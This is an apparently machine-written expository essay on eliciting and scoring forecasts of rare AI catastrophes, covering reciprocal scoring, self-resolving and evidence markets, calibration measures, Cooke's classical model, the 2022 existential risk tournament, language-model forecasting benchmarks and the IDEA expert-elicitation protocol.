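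The argument deals with laziness, but private knowledge is a harder problem. Karger and colleagues consider a forecaster who has found an obscure article in a foreign language. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%, so she should use it. If each has a 1% chance, that figure rises to 61%, and she has less reason to use it. An unpublished test result inside an AI company might have no chance of reaching the other team.

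Their formal model assumes that forecasters have no starting estimate, so nothing pulls their reports towards one. Each forecaster's evidence is then her best guess both of the truth and of what others will say. The model also assumes that forecasters care somewhat about the truth, which helps. If Ruth and Omar cared equally about the truth and about matching each other, they would report 32% after an alarm. That is better than 10%, but still well below the 47% they believe.

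Study 1 tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In early June 2021, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 people from the recruitment platform Prolific to three groups and asked them to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. One group competed for prizes under Brier scoring. The second competed for the same prizes, but its members were scored on how close their forecasts came to those of a panel of superforecasters. The control group entered a lottery unrelated to accuracy.

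| Group | Median error of central forecasts | Median error of full distributions | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |

(The scale sets the control group's average error at zero and its standard deviation at 1, so lower numbers are better.)

For central forecasts, reciprocal scoring did about as well as Brier scoring, and the small difference could easily be chance (p = 0.40). For full distributions, it did slightly worse (p = 0.03). Reciprocal scoring compares less well on averages than on medians, since Brier scoring improved the average central forecast by 0.18 and reciprocal scoring by 0.12. Still, people clearly worked harder and forecast better when they had to match a good panel than when they earned nothing for accuracy.

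That panel consisted of 17 superforecasters who were competing for prizes under Brier scoring, so their forecasts were tied to real outcomes. A panel on an unverifiable question would lack that tie. Lehmann adds that participants probably trusted the superforecasters' judgement far more than their own, which gave them a stronger reason to aim for the truth than a group of equals would have had. The questions also came with links to public data, so few participants could have had private knowledge to hide. The experiment therefore shows that a good reference panel can stand in for the outcome. It does not show that a panel stays good when its members are scored only against each other.

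For Study 2, in the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two comparable teams of a dozen accurate forecasters to predict US deaths from Covid-19, first without new policies and then under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. To elicit estimates of causal effects, they told the forecasters to assume that the government would act immediately and to hold everything else equal.

The teams had no contact, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Some of the ranking has held up. A ban on gatherings of more than 50 people and a prize for a vaccine both ranked near the bottom, and a later study of 114 European regions also found that restrictions on large gatherings did little. But the forecasters ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later analyses found only weak evidence for such orders.

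The forecasts of total deaths did worse. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but the reported total was just under 379,000, and the typical forecaster had given at most a 25% chance to a total that high. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, and the country had recorded almost 317,000 deaths by the end of September. Agreement between separate teams of good forecasters suggests that they were diligent, but teams that read the same models and news can make the same mistake.

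Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs. They put the average difference at 15%, which is small compared with disagreements about AI risk that span two orders of magnitude.

### A market that settles on its own last forecast

The pull towards common knowledge arises because Omar doesn't know what Ruth knows. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, remove it by letting each forecaster see all earlier forecasts. People arrive one at a time and replace the current forecast with their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast, r, then takes the place of the outcome in Hanson's logarithmic market rule. A forecaster who moved the market from q₀ to q receives

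r·ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

The last k forecasters receive a flat fee instead. Forecasters don't know when the market will close, so they can't tell whether they will be among the last k.

Suppose Ruth honestly reports 47% and Omar goes next. He combines her evidence with his own, and reports 88% if his test raised an alarm and 16% if it didn't. Ruth thinks his test has a 43% chance of raising an alarm, so she expects him to report 47% on average. In general, if a forecaster is honest and her successors build on her forecast, she expects their forecasts to equal hers on average.

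A forecaster who is scored against a later forecaster's report can gain by misleading him. Srinivasan and colleagues give the example of a market at 50%, where the first forecaster's evidence will lead her to believe either 49% or 99%, and the second forecaster has almost no evidence of his own. If she believes 49% and says so, he will stay close to 49%, and she will score −0.69 under the plain logarithmic score. If she claims 99% instead, he will believe her and report about 99%, and she will score about −0.06. The false report scores higher because it leads both forecasters to report the same confident forecast, while the honest one leaves both uncertain.

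The flat fees solve this by ensuring that the organiser scores a forecaster only when at least k people have followed her, each with evidence of their own. The more evidence they bring, the less her lie affects the last forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the gap between her belief and the last forecast she expects is at most ε if

k ≥ ln[ ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) / (4ε) ] / (−ln(1 − δ))

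Here η is the smallest probability that any forecaster's evidence can have, whether the event is true or false. δ measures how well the least informative forecaster's evidence distinguishes the two cases, and is zero if it doesn't distinguish them at all. If δ and η are both 0.1 and the tolerance ε is 0.01, the bracket is 222 and k is 52.

The tolerance is a difference in forecast probability, not in payment, so 0.01 means one percentage point. That is too wide for a rare harm. The table gives k for smaller tolerances and different kinds of evidence, with η = 0.1 throughout.

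| Each forecaster's evidence | δ | Within 1 point | Within 0.1 points | Within 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Omar's test | 0.29 | 16 | 23 | 29 |
| A test that is right 72% of the time | 0.10 | 52 | 74 | 95 |
| A test that is right 60% of the time | 0.02 | 268 | 382 | 496 |

These numbers guarantee the result, but fewer people might be enough. Greater precision requires fairly few extra people, because k grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Weak evidence requires many more, and most people's evidence about AI in 2050 is weak. The evidence must also be independent given the truth, so 50 researchers who have read the same ten papers don't supply 50 independent pieces of evidence.

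Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that an organiser could place k trusted forecasters at the end of the market. This would work in theory, but an organiser who had 52 independent experts and trusted them to be honest could ask them directly, without running a market.

Forecasters earn little by simply agreeing with one another, because the formula pays for improving on the previous forecast. If everyone gives the same number, every forecaster after the first receives nothing, apart from those on a flat fee. It matters, though, that everyone is scored against a single final forecast. If the organiser instead scores each person against whoever comes a fixed even number of places later, forecasters can alternate between 0% and 100%. Each forecast then matches its reference, while the previous forecast is as far from that reference as possible, so the payment is in theory infinite.

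The hardest assumption to accept is that everyone starts from the same prior and knows that everyone else does. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who share a prior, and whose current probabilities are common knowledge, must hold the same probability. Yet after eight weeks of argument, the concerned experts and the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration still gave estimates of 20% and 0.12%. Sceptics who saw someone report 20% evidently didn't conclude that this person had strong evidence and adopt that estimate. It seems far more likely that the two sides interpreted the same evidence differently.

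Suppose the two sides trade in a self-resolving market, neither will change its view, and the last forecaster is equally likely to come from either side and will report honestly. Everyone then expects the final forecast to average 10%, so everyone does best to report 10%, which neither side believes. If nine out of ten participants are sceptics, the best report is 2.1%. The market would be measuring how many participants are on each side, which an organiser could find out by counting them.

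### Settling on evidence instead of opinion

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting traders submit evidence as well as forecasts, and using that evidence to settle the market. Its main example is a market on which of two language models is better at a task. Traders submit test questions, and each question supports the models that answer it correctly. The market closes once it has K pieces of evidence. It then picks an answer at random, with each answer's probability proportional to e^(θ/τ), where θ is the share of the evidence that supports it and τ is a "temperature" that controls how random the choice is.

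To reward people for submitting evidence, the organiser starts with a large scale b in Hanson's rule and reduces it as good evidence accumulates. Logarithmic scores are negative, so a smaller scale makes a trader's score less negative, and whoever submitted the evidence keeps the difference. This reward is proportional to the entropy of her forecast, so evidence earns the most when that forecast is 50% and about 3% as much when it is 0.3%.

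The lottery is meant to stop traders from withholding evidence that would hurt their bets. Hossain and colleagues prove that a high enough temperature makes the effect of any one trader's evidence as small as the organiser likes. But it also weakens the effect of all the evidence combined. Suppose there are two answers, K is 100 and one trader holds five pieces of evidence. To guarantee that she can't shift the probability of either answer by more than one percentage point, the temperature must be 2.5. The market would then choose an answer with unanimous support only 60% of the time, and no trader would have a reason to report a probability outside 40% to 60%.

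Hossain and colleagues reply that the organiser can ignore the lottery and look at the evidence, which traders have had good reason to submit in full. That is a sensible answer for comparing two models, but it is less helpful for a catastrophe, because the share of arguments that support an outcome is not its probability. A hundred sound arguments could all support the claim that the risk is real without showing whether it is 0.3% or 20%.

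### What the experiments have found

In the first experimental test of peer prediction, Gao and co-authors (2014) had online workers repeatedly play a simple version in which each player received one of two signals and reported one of two answers. The researchers showed players what each combination of reports would pay. According to Lehmann, players soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, and a control group on a flat fee was more truthful. The game made collusion unusually easy, and honesty took no effort, so the flat fee's lack of incentive did little harm. Members of a forecasting panel have to work to form an opinion, so a flat fee might do worse there, but they might also meet the same colleagues every month, which could help them collude.

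Mandal and co-authors (2020) tried to find out whether peer prediction helps with long-term forecasts. Lehmann criticizes the study for including no long-term forecasting and inferring peer prediction's benefits for it from the finding that one scheme kept participants more engaged. In every group, the average error was larger than random guessing would have produced. Participants also weren't really playing against one another, because the study compared them with average forecasts from an earlier tournament, which had paid its members for accuracy on real outcomes.

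Experiments with markets that settle on their own prices are only slightly more informative. Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) asked people to estimate the share of black balls in an urn, and found such a market as accurate as one that paid according to the true share. However, few participants passed the comprehension check, and those who didn't understand how the market would settle may have traded as they would in an ordinary one. Slamka and co-authors (2012) divided 78 participants among four groups and found that three such designs did slightly worse than an ordinary market, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

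Two studies from 2025 are more encouraging. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee asked people to pick the right one of two boxes of marbles, and let them do unpaid tasks to earn extra draws from the right box. People did the most tasks when they were paid for being right and the fewest when they were paid a flat fee. Those who bet on other people's answers fell in between, and their extra effort made their choices more accurate. Unusually, the researchers explained the payments in full and never hinted that honesty was the best strategy. Yet a very similar scheme made no difference in another study, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

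Atanasov and co-authors studied events with low probabilities, which makes their experiment the closest to the problem of rare harms. They found that scoring people against a combined forecast improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did, compared with offering no incentive. A combined forecast is usually better than a single person's, so a participant who knows little has good reason to treat it as a stand-in for the truth, but an expert who thinks the crowd is wrong doesn't have that reason.

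Recent theoretical work has dealt with some of the other weaknesses. Most schemes guarantee only that honesty gives the highest expected score, so a risk-averse forecaster, or one competing for a single prize, may still prefer to lie. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) sets a stricter standard. If the others are honest, an honest respondent must be at least as likely as a dishonest one to beat any given score. She therefore has no reason to lie, whatever her attitude to risk. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) meets this standard for rankings, under certain assumptions about how people's rankings vary. Its method pays people according to how many pairs of items they put in the same order as another person. A company could use this to have staff rank ten ways in which a model might fail, but it would not learn from the ranking whether the most likely failure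 has a 1% or a 0.01% chance. So far, Yu has tested the method on simulated data and on a set of preferences about sushi.

Peer prediction is also starting to be used with language models as the respondents. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), one model estimates how likely a second model is to give a particular answer, then sees a third model's answer to the same question and estimates again. The third model's score is the increase in the log probability of the second model's actual answer. This rewards informative answers even when the model doing the estimating is too weak to judge them itself. The method has the same weakness as in the example of the engineers who flagged every model from one developer. Models that have learned from similar text may make the same mistakes, and an answer that repeats a shared mistake can score as well as a correct one.

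Researchers need questions with known answers to measure whether any of these schemes improves accuracy. Every favourable result about accuracy therefore comes from questions about marbles and urns or from short-term forecasts. Using these results to support a forecast for 2100 means assuming that people who do well on such questions, or under such incentives, also do well when nobody can check.

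## Whether accuracy on answered questions carries over to unanswered ones

We need a way to measure skill before we can ask whether it carries over to a forecast for 2100. A forecaster's average score is not enough, because it also depends on how hard her questions were. Someone who forecasts only near-certainties can have an excellent Brier score without knowing much.

### Measuring calibration

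The usual way to check calibration is to group forecasts by stated probability and count how often the events in each group happened. Suppose a forecaster has answered 1,000 questions, each about whether a different AI system will cause a reportable incident within a year. She gave 1% to 800 systems and 20% to the other 200. Incidents followed for 16 systems in the first group (2%) and 24 in the second (12%), so she underestimated the risk in the first group and overestimated it in the second.

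The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the average squared error splits exactly into three parts:

average squared error = Σₖ wₖ(qₖ − fₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f)

Here wₖ is the share of forecasts in group k, qₖ is the stated probability, fₖ is how often the events in that group happened, and f is the overall frequency, 4%. The first sum is the calibration error. The second is the resolution, which measures how well she told likely cases from unlikely ones. The last term is the error of someone who answered 4% every time. Her figures are 0.00136 − 0.00160 + 0.03840 = 0.03816. Her ability to tell cases apart reduced her error, but poor calibration cancelled most of that improvement.

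Her answers of 1% were half the observed frequency, yet they add only 0.00008 to the calibration error. Her answers of 20% add 0.00128, although there were a quarter as many of them and they were proportionally closer to the observed frequency. For rare harms, the frequencies themselves are therefore a better check than the calibration term.

Grouping also requires many answers. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) divides 178 resolved Polymarket contracts into ten groups, which leaves about 18 in each. In a group of that size, the observed frequency of 10% events has a standard error of seven percentage points. Cheap contracts paid out less often than their prices implied, as earlier research on betting would suggest, but the paper concludes that 178 markets are too few to establish this pattern.

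A study from October 2026 covered about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) summarises it as finding that events given a p% chance happened about p% of the time. But errors in different subjects can cancel out in the overall result. *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב* (Blizovsky, 2026) reports that, in the same study, the platforms overestimated the chances of events in military conflicts, international relations and technology, and underestimated them in elections. A good overall record is therefore weak evidence that a platform's estimates on AI questions are accurate.

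Questions with distant deadlines can distort the results further. Suppose forecasters correctly give 10% to each of 100 events that may happen by 2040. By 2030, five have happened and the other 95 questions are still open. Counting only the resolved questions makes it look as though events given 10% happen every time. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) looked for this effect in Metaculus data on 2,018 events. Only 35 had deadlines still in the future, but including them visibly changed the calibration curve. Leaving each question out until its deadline has passed, even if the answer is already known, avoids this bias.

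### How many answers it takes to tell 0.1% from 1%

Suppose one forecaster gives every event in a series a probability of 0.1%, another gives every event 1%, and we think at first that they are equally likely to be right. Each event that doesn't happen shifts the odds towards the first forecaster by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each event that does happen shifts them towards the second by a factor of 10. If none of the events happen, it takes about 331 questions for the odds to reach 20 to 1 in favour of the first forecaster.

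In general, the logarithm of the odds moves on average by the regret under the logarithmic rule, so the number of questions needed is about

ln 20 / 0.00674 ≈ 445 if 0.1% is correct

ln 20 / 0.01407 ≈ 213 if 1% is correct

Results can easily differ from these averages by chance. If 1% is correct, there is still a 12% chance that 213 questions pass without an event, and the odds would then favour the wrong forecaster by about 7 to 1. The test also compares only two given numbers. To show with 95% confidence that a risk is below 0.1%, an organiser would need about 3,000 questions without an event.

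The questions must also be independent. Forty questions about each of ten AI models may provide closer to ten pieces of evidence than 400. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found this problem in Polymarket's political markets. A link between trade size and calibration looked statistically significant at first, but was not significant once the analysis treated all trades in a market as one cluster.

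### Seed questions and Cooke's weights

Few organisers can collect hundreds of answers about rare events, so they test their experts on other questions. The best-known procedure is the "classical model", which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed and described in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Each expert answers around ten seed questions about quantities that the analyst knows, or will soon know, and the experts do not, giving a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for each. If an expert is well calibrated, over many questions 5% of the true values will fall below her 5th percentile, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above her 95th percentile.

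Her calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. If sⱼ is the share of N true values that fell in range j, and pⱼ is the share that should have, the analyst calculates

2N·Σⱼ sⱼ·ln(sⱼ/pⱼ)

and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Take an expert whose ranges miss five of ten true values, two on the low side and three on the high side, with the other five split three and two. Her statistic is 10.6 and her score is 0.014. A colleague with five true values in each middle range gets a statistic of 2.1 and a score of 0.55, which is 39 times as high.

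The analyst weights each expert by multiplying their calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off. Because calibration scores vary so much, one or two experts often end up with nearly all the weight.

Testing the weights on the same seed questions used to set them would prove little. In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights, and checked the combined forecast on the missing question. The weighted forecast beat a simple average in nine of 14 studies, a result at least that good being likely 21% of the time by chance. Cooke objected that this test is unfair to the weights, because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises her weight in the forecast for that question, when it should be low. Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) held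 out larger sets of questions in 33 later studies. The weighted forecast beat the simple average in 26 of them, which would happen by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

There is fairly good evidence that performance carries over from some seed questions to others in the same study. But the held-out questions also had known answers, and the same analysts had chosen them. A study about AI catastrophe could use benchmark scores or counts of reported incidents as seeds. This would show which experts give sensible ranges for those quantities, but almost nothing about the tails of their distributions. With ten seed questions, only about one value should fall outside a good expert's 90% ranges, which is too few to test probabilities as small as 0.3%, the median LEAP estimate for a catastrophe by 2030.

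### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came closer to testing the same people on near and distant questions about the same subject. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Over four stages, they refined their forecasts and written arguments in teams.

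According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute, the organisers offered rewards for accurate forecasts and prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting what others will answer. The table gives the median estimates for AI.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
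|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

By the arithmetic of the previous pages, we would need to count outcomes over about 80 to 160 independent centuries to favour either figure in the last column, 0.38% or 3%, over the other by 20 to 1.

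Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, although both had a financial incentive to share their best arguments. They think participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions where no answer would arrive to prove them wrong. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones. That pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable.

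Participants who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower risks, which seemed to favour the lower estimates. Among the top fifth of these predictors, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though the second figure comes from only five people. Hadshar suggests giving the better predictors' views more weight if this skill goes with accuracy, but notes that superforecasters had the advantage only in predicting one another, and that they are a small group whose members have often discussed forecasts together. A second problem is that the most worried participants overestimated how worried everyone else was. Anyone who assumes that others think roughly as she does will predict their answers badly if her own estimate is far above the median, whether or not she is right about AI.

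### What the first 38 answers showed

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
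| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result deserves some caution because it is another case of the early-resolution bias. The question asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so it had an answer in 2025 only because AI had already won gold. If AI had been slower, the question would still be open and the forecasters would look better. Leaving the Olympiad out raises the averages to 12.2% and 30.0%, but the underestimate remains.

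Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so, which means the errors did not come from a general pessimism about technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median expert had predicted 0.60 million and the median superforecaster 0.32 million.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individuals failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did better than individuals by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula. The formulas succeeded partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, and always predicting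 that nothing will happen scores very well on such questions as long as no event occurs.

The institute then compared each person's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Agreement about extinction among the most accurate people would have been a reason to trust their estimates.

This result doesn't rule out a modest link between accuracy and beliefs about risk. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to count as significant. Scores on 38 questions also depend a good deal on luck, and if luck accounts for half of their variation, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as 0.14, which is below that threshold. Thirty-eight answers also wouldn't separate a forecaster who says 0.1% from one who says 1%. If none of 38 such events happened, the odds would favour the first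 forecaster by only 1.4 to 1.

The superforecasters' answers to a follow-up survey suggest that their underestimate of AI progress is only limited evidence that they are also wrong about AI risk. Those who replied had a median estimate of 0.225% for extinction by 2100. They raised it to 1% when asked to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, with cheap AI able to replace human labour entirely. The AI experts who replied went from 2% to 6%. Underestimating progress can therefore explain a roughly fourfold difference in the superforecasters' own estimates, but the experts' median would still be six times theirs if both groups expected such AI.

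### Forecasts of AI progress since then

More recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. In a LEAP survey, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

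In the spring of 2026, LEAP's panellists again underestimated the speed of AI progress. They were forecasting the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that AI can complete with 80% success, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

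Todd (2026) scored 18 months of such forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and reported that superforecasters and the public were the furthest off, AI researchers did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts predicted faster progress than most but were still too low. One was a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026.

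Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the speed in their own scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment so far.

In a survey of 421 people who were unusually worried about AI, three-quarters put the chance that human-level AI leads to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, above 10%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the respondents' median forecasts for benchmark scores a year ahead were mostly close. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. But they expected the largest AI companies' annualised revenue to be $16 billion, and it was $30.4 billion. They also expected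 three times as much public concern about AI as there was.

The survey respondents' good benchmark forecasts do not show that they are right about extinction. They were forecasting one year ahead, while participants in the 2022 tournament were forecasting almost three years ahead. The respondents also probably followed AI more closely than most superforecasters. Within the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. On a survey question more closely related to the danger itself, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did.

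Together, these results are less evidence than their number suggests. Faster AI progress raises scores on mathematics, programming and software tasks at the same time, so everyone who expected slower progress underestimates all of them. Dozens of wrong benchmark forecasts may therefore reflect one mistake about the speed of AI progress. That mistake is a good reason to expect advanced AI sooner, but it is little evidence about what happens after advanced AI arrives, the subject of much of the disagreement about extinction.

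### Language models at superforecaster level

The case for taking the AIRO models' risk estimates seriously rests on *ForecastBench* (2024), which tests language models on questions that nobody can yet answer, so the models can't have learned the outcomes in training. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In the first results, superforecasters beat every model. They were still ahead in October 2025, when Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, described the gap as modest.

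By July 2026, some AI systems had probably closed the gap with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports no statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. For Cassi's system, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median.

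Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from July 2024. The superforecasters had worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams and update. The institute had listed the age of the human forecasts among its own caveats, and announced a new round for autumn 2026. Other evidence also points to rough equality. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.94).

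For rare catastrophes, a more serious question is how the models achieve their scores. For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with that price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did clearly better after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. When the institute ran its own, simpler models without showing them a price, they scored 51.5 on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 50. With the price, they scored 68.1, while copying it would have scored 70.9.

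No market on human extinction is heavily traded, so the AIRO models have no comparable price to start from. They search the web and can find published estimates such as LEAP's, but a model that relied on those would be repeating human opinion. If it ignored them, it would be forecasting without human estimates, which ForecastBench has hardly tested.

ForecastBench also can't show whether a model estimates small probabilities well, because its version of the Brier rule barely penalizes errors in them. The benchmark does include many unlikely events, since about half of its market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. But a model that answered 1% whenever the right answer was 0.1% would lose only 0.00008 per question, about a two-hundredth of the superforecasters' lead over the market price. Two models could therefore match the superforecasters equally well even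 if their probabilities for every rare event differed by a factor of ten.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary questions, and asks how its performance declines on unusual ones. When the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions about a year earlier, the models did significantly worse. Human and AI forecasters also seem to be weak at predicting AI itself. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, a few months before OpenAI announced its solution.

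The institute uses *Freeciv*, a strategy game, to test some of these skills. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on as often as they like, so they can observe the full range of outcomes and measure what a change causes. In principle, the same method could produce thousands of answers to a question about a rare disaster, enough to distinguish a probability of 0.1% from one of 1%. This would show whether a forecaster can estimate small probabilities in a world with fixed rules, but someone would still have to argue that the skill applies to a world where AI changes the rules.

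### What a clean record means for extinction

However long we wait, we can only score extinction forecasts for years in which humanity survived. A forecaster who gives extinction zero probability each year will therefore have a perfect record whenever anyone is alive to check it, while one who says 1% a year will have a slightly worse record, even if she is right. Philosophers disagree about whether survival is evidence for the lower probability, since nobody could have observed extinction.

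Smaller disasters offer a partial test because people would survive to score the forecasts. The LEAP experts gave a median chance of 62% to an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and 2% to one that kills more than a tenth of humanity. A person who held both views would put the chance of the larger disaster, given the smaller one, at about one in 30. An organiser could score her 62% forecast by 2050 at the latest, and her forecasts on similar questions with nearer dates sooner. Her accuracy on these questions would show how well she understands AI accidents that societies survive. It would not test her one-in-30 estimate, because she could multiply that estimate by ten without changing her score on any question about the smaller disaster.

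## Running a panel or a staff survey, and combining the answers

When past accuracy can't show whose estimate of a catastrophe to trust, a good deal depends on how the organiser asks for and combines the estimates. Experts in one late-2025 survey put the five-year chance of catastrophe from a single type of AI risk at 21.5%. In mid-2026, LEAP's median estimate for an AI catastrophe of any type by 2030 was 0.3%. Much of that gap comes from the surveys' different definitions of catastrophe.

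### The IDEA protocol, step by step

Most expert panels follow some version of the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer privately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") keeps the two rounds and adds a discussion between them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applied the protocol to cyberattacks that use AI.

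The organiser first has to define the event so that everyone answers the same question. Murray and colleagues split each type of attack into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack. An expert may know something about each of these but have no view on the total. But if the steps are too narrow, the model leaves out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a broader estimate, and two experts may picture different mechanisms for the same step.

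They also tie each estimate to something measurable. The organiser might tell an expert the hardest task on a coding benchmark that an imaginary AI model can solve more than nine times out of ten, then ask for the chance that a criminal group with full access to that model could develop a certain kind of malware. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve relating benchmark results to risk, which the organiser can reuse when a new model comes out.

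Recruitment is harder, because few people know both AI and the relevant kind of harm, and a single risk model can take up to a month of their part-time work. Those who agree may also be unusually worried or dismissive. The organiser can't fully prevent this, but she can record how she found people and how many declined. She then trains the participants with practice questions, since someone can know a lot about malware but have no consistent idea of what 5% means. Seed questions can be used for both training and testing.

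In the first round, each expert works alone and gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and her confidence that the truth lies between them. Considering both extremes is meant to reduce overconfidence. Working alone keeps the most senior or talkative person from influencing the others' estimates. The experts also write down their reasons, which the group then discusses, with superforecasters present to question them. The discussion should expose misread questions and evidence that only one person has. The experts don't have to agree, and they give their second estimates privately too, so nobody has to defend an earlier number in front of colleagues.

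Murray and colleagues tested whether one of their expert reviewers was reading critically. They sent him 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. Any organiser could easily copy this check, but three planted errors are few. A reviewer who decided whether to object to each figure by tossing a coin would catch all three one time in eight.

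The organiser's last task is to combine the answers. Suppose an attack needs two steps, and one expert gives each step a 10% chance while another gives each 50%. Their estimates for the whole attack are 1% and 25%, which average 13%. If she averaged each step separately, she would get 30% for each and 9% for the attack, because this mixes one expert's view of the first step with the other's view of the second. Murray and colleagues avoid this mixing by drawing one expert at random, calculating the risk from that person's estimates alone, and repeating the process many times.

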